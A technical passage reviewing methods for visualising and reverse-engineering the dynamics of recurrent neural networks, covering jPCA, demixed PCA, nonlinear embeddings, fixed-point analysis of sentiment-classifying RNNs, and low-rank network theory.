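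Some researchers prefer to keep the smoothing separate. *Flexible neural population dynamics govern the speed and stability of sensory encoding*, a study of the mouse visual cortex, used plain factor analysis instead of GPFA to keep control over the smoothing. Yu and colleagues advise checking that an extraction method's assumptions haven't produced the effect being studied. For example, someone who wants to know whether velocity changes smoothly can replace GPFA's covariance function with a triangular one, which assumes smoothness in position but not in velocity.

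### jPCA

jPCA looks for planes in which the state rotates. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, designed it for recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys. Their nine data sets each covered between 27 and 108 kinds of reach, which they called conditions.

They first averaged each neuron's firing over the trials of each condition and rescaled it so that very active neurons would not dominate. At each moment, they then subtracted the neuron's average over all conditions. Next, they applied PCA and kept six components. If x(t) is the resulting list of six coordinates, the difference between successive values gives an estimate of its velocity ẋ(t). The last step is to find the matrix that best predicts velocity from position, by least squares over all times and conditions:

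ẋ = M x, with M = −Mᵀ

The condition M = −Mᵀ makes M skew-symmetric and restricts the fitted motion to rotation. Because xᵀMx is then zero, the velocity Mx is perpendicular to the line from the origin to x, and the distance from the origin never changes. In two dimensions, M has rows (0, −ω) and (ω, 0), and the state circles the origin at ω radians per unit of time.

The eigenvalues of a skew-symmetric matrix are imaginary and come in pairs, iω and −iω. Six dimensions therefore give three perpendicular planes, each with its own rotation speed ω. The two eigenvectors for a pair, v₁ and v₂, are complex, but if they are scaled to be complex conjugates, v₁ + v₂ and i(v₁ − v₂) are real and span the plane. The first jPCA plane is the one with the largest ω.

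The six new axes span the same space as the six principal components, so jPCA only turns the axes within that space and cannot recover a pattern that PCA has discarded. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* also keeps only six components, to avoid finding spurious rotations.

In the monkey recordings, all the conditions rotated the same way, although some reaches curved clockwise and others anticlockwise. This agreement is informative, but the direction of rotation has no meaning by itself, as in a PCA plot, because Churchland and colleagues choose the axes so that the net rotation is anticlockwise. The first plane captured 28% of the total variance on average, about as much as the second and third principal components together.

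### Why the fit needs an unconstrained comparison

A skew-symmetric fit returns planes and speeds for almost any data. In two dimensions, the best value is

ω = Σ(x₁ẋ₂ − x₂ẋ₁) / Σ(x₁² + x₂²)

which is zero only if the clockwise and anticlockwise contributions cancel exactly. Take a network in which states above the horizontal axis move left and states below it move right, at a speed equal to their distance from the axis: ẋ₁ = −x₂ and ẋ₂ = 0. Every path is a straight line. If the recorded states are spread evenly in all directions, the fit nevertheless gives ω = 0.5 and accounts for half of the squared velocity.

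Churchland and colleagues therefore also fitted ẋ = Mx with no restriction on M. The unrestricted matrix can describe growth, decay and shearing as well as rotation, so it fits at least as well as the rotation-only matrix. *Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces* measures how nearly the activity is purely rotational by dividing the rotation-only fit's R² by the unrestricted fit's R², where R² is the share of the variation in velocity that a fit explains. In the straight-line example, the unrestricted matrix fits perfectly and the ratio is 0.5.

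For the monkey recordings, the skew-symmetric fit was nearly as good as the unconstrained one. It was much worse for two types of simulated population, one with units that encoded hand velocity and speed, and one with units that encoded a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. These controls show that the result doesn't follow simply from firing that rises and falls several times during a reach.

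The ratio can be high even when both matrices fit poorly. If the unconstrained matrix explains 30% of the variation in velocity and the skew-symmetric one explains 27%, the ratio is 0.9, but most of the variation is noise or comes from nonlinear dynamics. Papers should report both R² values along with the ratio.

Artificial networks raise a further problem because their states change in discrete steps. If the state turns by an angle φ per step around a perfect circle, the difference between successive states points partly inward, and the ratio is cos²(φ/2). For the two-unit oscillator described earlier, which turns 18 degrees per step, the ratio is 0.98. For a network that completes a circle in four steps, it is only 0.5, the same as for the straight-line motion above, even though the rotation is perfect. When the steps are this large, it makes more sense to fit a rotation matrix that takes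 x(t) directly to x(t+1).

Subtracting the average over conditions can also remove the structure of interest. If a network runs through the same loop with the same timing in every condition, the average is that loop, and nothing remains after the subtraction. Churchland and colleagues subtracted the average because rotation that is the same in every condition gives only one view of the process, which makes it hard to tell whether dynamics or something more trivial produced the rotation. For a network that generates a single sequence, the analyst has to either skip the subtraction or start the runs at different points on the loop.

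Researchers have also used jPCA on artificial networks. *Dynamical Motor Control Learned with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* applied it to an artificial controller trained to produce movements. The controller's states rotated at the same frequency for different targets, and the size and starting phase of the rotation were related to the target. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* found strong rotation during the delay period of its trained network and interpreted it as a by-product of units becoming active one after another.

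These interpretations differ over what the rotation means, and a later section covers the dispute over whether jPCA rotations are artefacts. An analysis can also miss real structure. *Bayesian inference of structured latent spaces from neural population activity* notes that when latent paths aren't ordered by reach direction, researchers have taken this as evidence that the motor cortex is a dynamical system and doesn't represent movement, but warns that shortcomings in the analysis could explain the missing order.

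### Axes fitted to task variables

A task variable can matter a great deal to a network's output and still account for little of its variance. Suppose two units carry a choice s, which is 1 or −1, and an unrelated quantity n with mean zero and variance 1:

h = 3n (1, 0) + s (0.6, 0.8)

The choice contributes 10% of the total variance. The first principal component lies about 3 degrees from the axis of unit 1 and accounts for 94% of the variance, nearly all of it due to n. A plot of that component alone would barely separate the two choices.

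Targeted dimensionality reduction finds an axis for the choice by regression. The approach is associated with Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, who studied monkeys that had to select a relevant sensory input and integrate it towards a choice. They also trained a recurrent network that reproduced the population dynamics. The input to the method is the activity on many trials, with labels for each trial's task variables. For unit j at time t on trial k, the regression is

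hⱼ(t, k) = βⱼ₀(t) + βⱼ₁(t) · choice(k) + βⱼ₂(t) · stimulus(k) + error

The regression can include more terms, one for each variable. The choice coefficients of all the units form a vector in state space that shows how the population's activity shifts when the choice variable increases by one. The analyst can reduce noise by keeping only the part of this vector that lies within the space of the leading principal components. Because the coefficients change over time, the analyst usually uses the vector from the time when it is longest. Finally, the analyst makes the axes for the different variables perpendicular to one another.

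In the example, regression on s recovers the direction (0.6, 0.8), given enough trials. But the state's coordinate along that direction is s + 1.8n, so n contributes more than three times as much variance as s. The coordinate of unit 2 is 0.8s, which does not depend on n. The direction in which a variable moves the state is therefore different from the direction that best reads the variable out.

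Making the axes perpendicular can solve this problem, but even with the same network and data, the result depends on which axis is kept fixed. If the analyst includes n in the regression, keeps its axis (1, 0) and makes the choice axis perpendicular to it, the choice axis becomes (0, 1) and separates the choices cleanly. If the analyst keeps the choice axis and adjusts the axis for n instead, the choice coordinate still mixes choice with n.

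Demixed PCA avoids the conflict by using separate directions for reading a variable out and for rebuilding the activity. Kobak and colleagues set out the method in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016). The analyst first averages the activity within each combination of conditions and splits it into parts that depend on time, on the stimulus, on the choice and on their combinations. If X is the full table of centred activity and X_φ is the part that depends on variable φ, the method looks for two matrices that minimise

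‖X_φ − F_φ D_φ X‖²

The decoder D_φ turns the full activity into a few coordinates, and the encoder F_φ turns those coordinates back into the pattern of activity due to φ. In the example, the decoder for the choice is (0, 1.25), which gives exactly s, and the encoder is (0.6, 0.8). If one variable needs several coordinates, they are ordered by how much of that variable's contribution they explain. Ordinary PCA would minimise the error in rebuilding X as a whole, so it would favour n.

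Both methods return axes only for the variables that the analyst labels, but a network may organise its activity around something else, such as the number of steps left in a sequence. Demixed PCA also needs data for every combination of conditions, which can be a problem if a well-trained network never makes the wrong choice for a clear stimulus.

A readout axis can also separate choices by chance. With 100 units and 50 noisy trials, a linear decoder can usually fit even randomly assigned labels perfectly. To be convincing, the axis has to separate the choices on trials that weren't used to fit it.

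A single fixed axis may not be enough to track how a network encodes a variable. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, used a newer method for finding task-relevant dimensions and found that several dimensions carried information about context, decisions and sensory input. The representations first accumulated along a line and later rotated. If a variable's direction rotates away from a fixed axis, its coordinate along that axis shrinks, and a plot of that coordinate could make the variable appear to be fading when it is still encoded in another dimension.

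### Nonlinear and learned embeddings

All the methods so far use straight axes. A nonlinear embedding can flatten a twisted surface into two dimensions, which is useful when a trajectory has few degrees of freedom but extends into many dimensions. Yu and colleagues mention earlier studies that used locally linear embedding. This technique expresses each state as a weighted combination of its neighbours, then finds points in a low-dimensional space that can be reconstructed from their neighbours with the same weights, as closely as possible.

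Two later methods are now more familiar. The first, t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), starts from a set of states hᵢ and gives each a position yᵢ on the page. It converts distances into two sets of neighbour probabilities, one for the states and one for the page:

p(j|i) ∝ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

q(i, j) ∝ 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

After making p symmetric, the algorithm moves the points on the page until q matches p as closely as possible. The penalty is large if two near neighbours end up far apart and small if two distant states end up close together. The plot therefore preserves neighbourhoods much better than long distances, and the gap it shows between two clusters may be much larger or smaller than the real one.

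Uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP) has a similar aim. It links each state to its nearest neighbours, weights the links by distance, and arranges the points so that strongly linked ones lie close together. It often preserves more of the overall layout than t-SNE, but this depends on the settings and the starting arrangement, and neither method guarantees it.

Neither method shows speed reliably, because both adjust their scale to the local density of states. In t-SNE, each σᵢ is small where states are crowded and large where they are sparse. Suppose a network moves slowly for 90 steps of length 0.01, then crosses state space in 10 steps of length 1. The slow stretch covers 0.9 of a total distance of 10.9, or about 8%. If the embedding spaced neighbouring states equally, the slow stretch would take up 90% of the drawn path. A slow point and a fast transition could then look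 alike, although the difference between them may be the most important fact about the dynamics.

An embedding may place the ends of a path close together even if they are far apart in state space, or it may cut open a real loop to fit it among other paths. This can happen when an analyst samples a path finely, because the nearest neighbours of most states are then the states just before and after them. The neighbour links form a chain, which provides little information about how the path should bend. As with an apparent crossing, the researcher can check distances in the full state space. It also helps to leave out neighbours from nearby times and see whether the path still returns to the same region on later laps.

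CEBRA (2023) learns an embedding by training a neural network to map each moment of activity, or a short window around it, to a point, usually on the surface of a sphere. Training pairs a reference moment with one that should be similar, because it is close in time or has a similar label, such as the animal's position. It then moves the paired points closer together and other points farther away. The trained network can also map new data, which standard t-SNE cannot do.

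The choice of training pairs determines what closeness in the embedding means. If the labels are positions on a circular track, the training itself favors a ring. The restriction to a sphere can also force a circle, since every output with two coordinates and length 1 lies on one whatever the network does. A CEBRA ring is informative if it persists when training uses time alone, or if it predicts position on new data much better than an embedding trained with shuffled labels.

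MARBLE (2025) embeds patterns of local motion. It takes states together with the direction in which each one is moving, links neighbouring states to approximate the surface they lie on, and describes the flow around each state. A neural network then turns each description into a point, and is trained so that neighbouring states receive similar points. Two points lie close together if the local motion is similar, even when the states are in different parts of the surface. This helps researchers compare networks whose units do not correspond, because they can measure the distance between the networks' clouds of points. The line joining successive points shows how the local flow changes during a run, not where the state goes, though it is easy to misread as a trajectory of states.

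A researcher needs an inverse map to start a network from a point in the plot. PCA and the other linear methods provide one, but nonlinear embeddings need an approximation or a separately trained decoder.

| Method | Main assumption | Structure it favours | Map back to network states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPFA | A few smooth latents drive all shared activity, and each unit has its own noise | Smooth paths without sudden jumps | Yes, to smoothed states: A z + b |
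| jPCA | Velocity depends linearly on position, through rotation alone | Circular paths that turn the same way in all conditions | Yes, within the retained components, after undoing the scaling and restoring the averages |
| Targeted projection | Activity depends linearly on the named task variables | Separation by those variables | Yes, for the part of the state along the chosen axes |
| Demixed PCA | Averaged activity splits into parts due to each variable, which linear decoders can recover | Separate components for each variable | Yes, approximately, through the encoders |
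| t-SNE | Near neighbours matter more than long distances | Clusters and unbroken strands | No |
| UMAP | States lie on a surface that links between neighbours can describe | Clusters and connected strands | Approximate only |
| CEBRA | Moments close in time or in label should lie close together | Shapes that follow the labels or the passage of time | No, unless the researcher trains a decoder |
| MARBLE | States lie on a smooth surface with a smooth flow | Groups of states with similar local motion | No, because a point describes a flow pattern and not a state |

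## From the path to the rule that produces it

A plotted path shows where the hidden state went during particular runs. A claim about dynamics also covers where the state would go from any nearby starting point, including points no run has visited. In an artificial network, the researcher can apply the update F to any state, but F is a nonlinear function of hundreds of numbers, so nobody can examine it everywhere. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) proposed examining F closely in a few places, the states where the network barely moves.

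### Searching for states that barely move

The search needs a measure of speed. With the input held at a constant value u, let

q(h) = ½ |F(h, u) − h|²

The difference F(h, u) − h is the step the network would take from h, so q is half the squared length of that step. It is zero at fixed points and nowhere else. The researcher runs the network on its task, picks some of the states it visits, and adjusts h from each one to lower q until q stops falling. This search doesn't follow the path the network would take. End points where q is zero, to within numerical error, are fixed points, and those where q is small but nonzero are slow points. Sussillo and Barak worked in continuous time, where F gives the velocity directly and q is ½|F|², but they note that the method also works for networks that update in steps. It can also be applied to language models that repeat a block of layers, which a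 later section covers.

Simpler methods miss saddle points. Running a network forward finds stable fixed points, and running it backward finds fixed points that repel in every direction, but the state moves away from saddle points in both cases.

Saddles mattered in a network of 1,000 units that Sussillo and Barak trained to store three bits, each of which an input pulse could set to 1 or −1. They ran the search from 600 visited states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The other 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and paths that started just beside them led to the stored memories. To see whether the network used these saddles, Sussillo and Barak varied the strength of a pulse that switches one memory to another. At intermediate strengths, the path passed closer and closer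 to a saddle between the two.

Slow points can matter even if no fixed point exists. Sussillo and Barak give a two-dimensional example:

ẋ₁ = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)

ẋ₂ = x₁ − x₂

When a is −0.3, there are two fixed points. As a rises, they approach each other and merge at a = 0. When a is 0.3, there are none, but q still has a local minimum at (0.5, 0.65), where both coordinates fall at a rate of only 0.15. Nearby paths converge on a common route past this point and slow down as they go. A search for only exact fixed points would find nothing here, although the point shapes every path around it.

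How slow a point needs to be depends on the task. In another experiment, a network of 100 units had to output the average of the last two input pulses, which required holding two values in memory. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, with two apparent fixed points on it. Without further input, the state drifted across the sheet over 1,000 seconds of simulated time. But the drift was negligible over a trial of about 30 seconds, so the sheet works as a memory for this task, though it would not for a much longer one.

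### Reading the eigenvalues

Close to a fixed point h*, the nonlinear update behaves almost like a linear one. If δ(t) = h(t) − h* is the distance from the fixed point along each axis, then

δ(t+1) ≈ J δ(t), with Jᵢⱼ = ∂Fᵢ/∂hⱼ

where J is the Jacobian, calculated at h* with the same constant input. For the plain network with a tanh, Jᵢⱼ is (1 − hᵢ*²) Wᵢⱼ. A unit whose activity is near 1 or −1 therefore hardly responds to small changes, however strong its connections are.

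Each update multiplies an eigenvector of J, which is a pattern of activity, by its eigenvalue λ, so k steps multiply it by λᵏ. A magnitude below 1 means that the pattern fades and a magnitude above 1 means that it grows, in both cases with a time constant of

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

steps. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair describes a rotation in a plane. Take the pair 0.98·exp(±0.2i). The magnitude, 0.98, gives a time constant of 1/0.0202, or about 50 steps. The angle is 0.2 radians per step, so a full turn takes 2π/0.2, or about 31 steps. In that time the distance from the fixed point falls to 0.98³¹, or about 53% of what it was. The state spirals inward, and the oscillation is visible for only a few turns.

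| Eigenvalue | Motion near the fixed point |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | The displacement halves at every step |
| 0.999 | The displacement fades with a time constant of about 1,000 steps |
| −0.9 | The state switches sides at every step and moves 10% closer |
| 1.02 | The displacement grows with a time constant of about 50 steps |
| 0.98·exp(±0.2i) | The state spirals inward, turning once in about 31 steps |
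| 1.01·exp(±0.314i) | The state spirals outward, turning once in about 20 steps |

The last row describes the two-unit oscillator from earlier in the report, at the origin. Its eigenvalues show how long a lap takes and that the state moves away from the origin. They don't show that the state settles on a loop, because a linear system with these eigenvalues would spiral outward forever.

In continuous time, the real part of an eigenvalue gives the rate of growth or decay, with zero as the boundary between them, and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. The discrete-time pair 0.98·exp(±0.2i) corresponds to −0.02 ± 0.2i if one step lasts one unit of time.

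At a slow point, the approximation has an extra constant term, the drift F(h*, u) − h*. Sussillo and Barak require the linear term to be larger than both the drift and the quadratic term that the approximation leaves out. These conditions can hold in a ring-shaped region around the slow point, because the drift dominates very close to the point and the quadratic term dominates too far from it.

Eigenvalues describe what happens to each pattern separately, but the patterns need not be perpendicular. If they overlap, they can cancel at first and then fade at different rates, so their sum grows before it shrinks. This is how Bondanelli and Ostojic's stable linear networks could make large excursions. Eigenvalues below 1 therefore rule out lasting growth near the fixed point but not a temporary excursion.

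### A network that generates sine waves

Sussillo and Barak tested whether fixed points help to explain a network that produces a continuing pattern and so never comes to rest. Their network had 200 units and one input, which took one of 51 constant values. For each value, the network had to output a sine wave of a different frequency, from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time (periods of about 63 to 10 units). During training, a brief sine-wave input set the starting state for each frequency, but after training the constant input was enough to produce the wave.

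Plotted along the first three principal components, the paths form 51 loops. The researchers searched for fixed points from states on each loop, with the input held at that loop's value, and found one in the middle of every loop. The four slowest oscillations each had a second fixed point outside the loop, which the researchers left out of the analysis. Each fixed point depends on its input, so none of them exists when the input is absent.

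Each central fixed point had 198 stable directions and two unstable ones, which belonged to a complex pair of eigenvalues. A state near the centre therefore spirals outward in one plane while its displacements in all other directions shrink. The imaginary part of that pair closely matched the target frequency for all 51 inputs. This is much stronger evidence than the loops in the plot, because a rhythmic input could also produce a loop, whereas here the speed of rotation can be predicted from the weights and a constant input.

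The loops lie far from the fixed points, where a linear approximation might easily fail, so the match needs an explanation. Sussillo and Barak compared the sizes of the linear and quadratic terms along the paths and found that the linear term was at least twice as large on all 51. As with the two-unit oscillator, the eigenvalues account for the frequency of the sine wave, but its constant amplitude must come from the nonlinearity. This was a single trained network, but the oscillating networks in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* had the same arrangement of loops and fixed points.

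### A line of slow points that adds up evidence

The best-known use of the method on text is *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), in which Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained networks to classify reviews as positive or negative. They used four designs, including the LSTM and the plain recurrent network, and three collections of text: 500,000 reviews from Yelp, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each combination, they analysed the network that did best on validation data.

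Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, which classified 95.05% of test reviews correctly. Across 1,000 test reviews, two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variance of its states. The states of an untrained LSTM reading the same reviews spread over many more dimensions. In the plane of the first two components, the trained network's state started near the middle. Positive words moved it towards one end, negative words moved it towards the other, and neutral words barely moved it.

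This picture suggests a line attractor, which is a line of fixed points. Nearby states return to the line and can stay anywhere along it. To test this, Maheswaranathan and colleagues set the input to zero and searched for fixed points, starting from states the network had visited. They found about 500 points that met their cut-off for q. These points lay along a nearly straight curve in the direction of the readout weights. The cut-off allowed the average unit to change by no more than about 0.0001 per step. Even if every change were in the same direction, the average unit would change by less than 0.02 over a Yelp review of average length, about 175 words.

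The eigenvalues at these points show how long the network retains information about earlier words. The slowest-decaying pattern had a time constant of around 1,000 words, so about 84% of a displacement along it would remain at the end of an average-length review. The next two had time constants of around 100 words, so about 17% would remain. Most of the other patterns faded within a few words.

The eigenvectors show what the network stores. If x is the input for a word and J_inp is the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to the input, the lasting effect of the word is approximately

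λ₁ᵏ r₁ (ℓ₁ᵀ J_inp x)

after k more words. The left eigenvector ℓ₁ determines how much of the word's immediate effect goes into the slow pattern, and the right eigenvector r₁ gives the direction in which that part moves the state. The quantity in brackets was large and of opposite sign for positive and negative words, and close to zero for neutral ones. The direction r₁ ran along the line of slow points. So each word with a clear sentiment pushes the state a little way along the line, where it stays until the next such word. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the networks mostly count positive and negative words.

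Counting ignores word order and can't be the whole explanation. On Yelp, the three gated designs beat a classifier that uses only word counts by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points, perhaps because they handle phrases such as "not bad". Later work by two of the same researchers, which Aitken and colleagues summarise, found that a word such as "not" moves the state into an additional subspace. On IMDB, however, all four recurrent designs did slightly worse than the word-count classifier.

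The linear approximation's error over one step was about 10% of the length of the state. These errors accumulated over many steps, and a linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. The mechanism also varied more than the paper's emphasis on universality suggests, since the plain recurrent network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation.

Aitken and colleagues found that with N unordered classes, the slow points filled N − 1 dimensions. They formed a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four, with one readout direction pointing to each corner. When the classes had an order, as star ratings do, the slow points lay near a plane even with five classes.

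Both studies examine networks that classify text rather than generate it. These networks receive words from outside and give one answer at the end. The line and the triangle explain how a network retains evidence, but a generator must also move from one output to the next without words supplied from outside.

### How weights confine the state

The search for fixed points starts from a trained network and works out what it does. Another line of research starts from the weights and asks which paths they allow. The simplest case is a connection matrix of rank one, which can write activity into only one direction. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, and later Herbert and Ostojic (2022), in *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, write it as

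W = m nᵀ / N

where m and n are lists of N numbers, one per unit. Let x be the list of summed inputs to the units, before the squashing function. In continuous time, with an external input of strength u(t) that reaches the units in the pattern I,

τ ẋ = −x + W tanh(x) + I u(t)

where τ is now the time constant of a single unit. The recurrent term is m multiplied by a single number, (1/N) nᵀ tanh(x). Whatever the units are doing, the connections can only push the state along m, and the input can only push it along I.

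To see what happens in every other direction, take any vector w perpendicular to both m and I. Multiplying the equation by wᵀ removes both pushes and leaves

τ d(wᵀx)/dt = −wᵀx

so any activity along w fades, and after five time constants less than 1% of it remains. A state that starts in the plane of m and I therefore stays there, and a state that starts outside the plane approaches it. In a network that updates in steps without the leak term −x, the summed inputs reach the plane after a single step.

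Within the plane, two coordinates describe the state completely: x = κm + vI. If m and I point in different directions, substituting this into the equation and matching the terms along each gives

τ κ̇ = −κ + (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ tanh(κ mⱼ + v Iⱼ)

τ v̇ = −v + u(t)

The coordinate v is a smoothed copy of the input. All the recurrent computation is in κ, and the equation for κ contains only κ, v and the fixed weights. Two variables therefore describe a network of any size, with no projection and no loss of information. However, only the summed inputs lie in the plane. PCA applied to the activities can find more than two components because of the bending described earlier.

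The angles between the vectors determine what such a network can do. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic distinguish three arrangements. If n is perpendicular to both m and I, the network just passes the input on. If n overlaps with I, the input drives the state into the m direction. And if the overlap between n and m, measured by mᵀn/N, is greater than 1, the network can hold a nonzero state with no input at all. For example, let every entry of m be 1 or −1 and let n = 2m. Without input, the equation becomes

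τ κ̇ = −κ + 2 tanh κ

This has an unstable fixed point at zero and stable ones at about 1.92 and −1.92, so the network can store one bit.

Under constant input, a network like this cannot sustain a rhythm in continuous time. Once v has become constant, κ moves along a line and has only one velocity at each point. A rhythm would require κ to pass the same point in both directions, so κ must settle instead. If time advances in discrete steps, κ can jump over the fixed point and keep oscillating. For example, with n = −2m and no leak term, it can alternate between 1.92 and −1.92.

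Real and trained networks rarely have weights of exactly rank one. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic added random connections to the rank-one part and simulated 3,500 units responding to an input. The two leading principal components still lay in the plane of m and I, but the random connections created activity in the remaining directions, and this activity grew as the connections got stronger. If the random connections are strong enough, the network's activity becomes chaotic.

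Herbert and Ostojic instead deleted a random fraction s of the connections, which makes the rank of the matrix formally equal to the number of units. One large eigenvalue remains, multiplied by 1 − s, and the deletions scatter small eigenvalues around zero. In one of their networks of 300 units, deleting half the connections reduces the large eigenvalue from 1.44 to 0.72 and spreads the small ones over a disc with a radius of about 0.46. The network keeps a preferred direction but can no longer sustain activity, which requires an eigenvalue above 1. When they strengthened the remaining connections to compensate, a network of 2,000 units with 90% of its connections missing still performed a task that requires integrating an input over time.

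### Higher rank and loops

A matrix of rank R is a sum of R such products. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, give the general form:

W = (1/N) Σᵣ m⁽ʳ⁾ n⁽ʳ⁾ᵀ

x = Σᵣ κᵣ m⁽ʳ⁾ + Σₛ vₛ I⁽ˢ⁾

τ κ̇ᵣ = −κᵣ + (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ tanh(Σₗ κₗ mⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ + Σₛ vₛ Iⱼ⁽ˢ⁾)

The derivation is the same as before, with one coordinate for each direction in which the weights can change the activity and one for each input pattern. The resulting equations are exact for a network of any finite size.

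Two directions are enough for a loop. Suppose that the network is large, has no input, and draws the entries of the four vectors from a single Gaussian distribution with mean zero, in which the entries of m⁽¹⁾ and m⁽²⁾ have equal variance. The theory of Beiran and colleagues then reduces the sum over units to a single gain G, the average slope of the tanh across units. If each n overlaps by 1.1 with its own m, and by 0.3 and −0.3 with the other one, the equations are

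τ κ̇₁ = −κ₁ + G (1.1 κ₁ − 0.3 κ₂)

τ κ̇₂ = −κ₂ + G (0.3 κ₁ + 1.1 κ₂)

At the origin G is 1, and the eigenvalues are 0.1 ± 0.3i in units of 1/τ. The state spirals outward at a rate that would complete a turn in about 21 time constants. As it moves out, more units approach their limits and G falls. Growth stops when 1.1G = 1, and the state then follows a circular limit cycle. There it rotates at 0.3G, or about 0.27, so a turn takes about 23 time constants. The period estimated from the fixed point at the origin is only 9% too short, even though the state never returns there.

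This example suggests why the linear analysis of the sine-wave generator worked so well. Sussillo and Barak describe the central fixed points of that network as slightly unstable, so the gain has to fall only a little before the trajectory closes into a loop. If the overlaps were 2 instead of 1.1, the growth would stop at G = 0.5 and the true period would be twice the predicted one.

Rank limits the number of coordinates but largely doesn't determine how they change over time. Beiran and colleagues divide the units into populations, groups whose entries in the vectors come from the same Gaussian distribution. With one population, a network can have at most two stable fixed points, whatever its rank. With enough populations, a rank-R network can approximate any R-dimensional system of equations as closely as desired over a bounded range. So if a network has rank two and receives no input,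 a researcher can conclude that its state moves on a plane, but not whether it cycles, settles or does something more complicated there.

Feedback from the output creates low-rank structure too. If a network receives its own output through fixed weights, the loop from units to output and back acts as an extra recurrent matrix whose rank is at most the number of outputs. Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory network had three outputs that fed back into it, and they trained only the weights from the units to those outputs. Training therefore changed the effective recurrent weights by a matrix of rank three.

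### Low-rank models fitted to trajectories

A researcher can also work backwards and look for the simplest low-rank network that reproduces the paths of a network with unrestricted weights. Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, train the vectors m, n and I to minimise the squared difference between each unit's recorded activity and that of a matching unit in the model. They repeat the fit with increasing rank and stop when a higher rank hardly improves it.

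They tried this on full-rank networks that had to report the average sign of one of two signals, depending on a cue. Rank-one models reproduced the paths accurately and performed the task when connected to the original readout. Keeping only the strongest directions of the original weight matrix instead required a rank of 4 or 5 to do as well, and a much higher rank for some training settings. The strongest directions in the weights are evidently not always the ones that matter most for the paths.

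The fitted model predicted how silencing units would affect the original full-rank network. The model's weights divided the units into groups, two of which responded strongly to the cues. In the model, silencing one of these groups impaired the task only under one cue, and silencing the other impaired it only under the other cue. Valente and colleagues silenced the same units in the full-rank network and found the same pattern, although the groups weren't visible in that network's own weights.

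A model can fit the paths well without recovering the connection weights. Valente and colleagues fitted models to paths from low-rank networks whose weights they knew. The models explained 91% to 98% of the variance of the paths, yet the correlation between true and fitted weights was only 0.39 to 0.57. This happens because the vector n enters the equation for κ only through a sum over all units, and many different lists of numbers give nearly the same sum. After the researchers removed the part of n that has no effect on the motion, the correlation rose to between 0.93 and 0.99 on three tasks but only to 0.63 on the fourth. A rank-one fit thus shows that rank-one weights are enough to produce the recorded paths, but not that the rest of the original matrix has no effect. A later section describes evidence that high-rank weights also matter.

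Valente and colleagues used a model without randomness, so it can only treat irregularities in the data as part of the dynamics or leave them out. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, add noise to the coordinates and estimate its strength along with the weights. They trained a rank-two network to oscillate, added noise to both its state and the recorded activity, and fitted a second network to the noisy recordings. The second network recovered the flow around the loop traced by the oscillation and the level of noise in the state.

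Whether a model attributes variability to noise or to dynamics affects how many dimensions it needs. On a recording from 64 electrodes on a human scalp, the noisy model of Pals and colleagues needed three dimensions to match the quality that an earlier model without noise had reached with 16. They suggest that simple dynamics with noise explain such data as well as complicated, chaotic dynamics do. If so, the number of dimensions in a fitted model depends on an assumption about noise as well as on the system that produced the data.

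### Changing inputs, missed points and hidden coordinates

A fixed point describes where a network would go if its input stopped changing. If the input keeps changing, the state may never get near one. Suppose a single unit follows h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + u(t). With u held at 1 it settles at 2, and with u held at −1 it settles at −2. If u alternates between 1 and −1 at every step, the state ends up alternating between about 0.67 and −0.67. It stays far from both fixed points, although at each step it moves toward the one for the current input. Sussillo and Barak leave inputs that vary during the analysis as a possible extension of their method. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could use zero input as a baseline because most words moved the state very little, but there is no such convenient baseline for a network that must react strongly to every character.

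Generators raise a special version of this problem because their input is their own output. Suppose a unit follows h(t+1) = tanh(0.5h(t) + 0.7u(t)). With u held at zero, the origin is stable. If the unit's own activity is fed back as u, the update becomes tanh(1.2h(t)), the origin is unstable, and the state settles near 0.66 or −0.66. The researcher therefore has to include the feedback in F before searching, or the results will be wrong for the running generator. This works for a network that feeds back a continuous output. A text generator that draws each character at random has no single F to search, but the researcher can study the update for each possible character, or follow how small changes grow and shrink along particular runs.

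The search can also miss fixed points. It starts from visited states and moves downhill on a surface with many valleys, so it finds only the points that those states lead to. Using more starting states reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Pals and colleagues describe a search that is guaranteed to find every fixed point in low-rank networks whose activation function is made of straight pieces. If each unit's function has one bend, N units divide the state space into as many as 2ᴺ regions, and the update is linear within each. Each region can hold its own fixed point, so checking them all is impractical for large N. But the state of a rank-R network without input lies in an R-dimensional subspace, which crosses far fewer regions. For 100 units and rank two, there are at most 5,051 regions to check instead of about 10³⁰. The guarantee doesn't extend to networks with a tanh activation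 function or high-rank weights.

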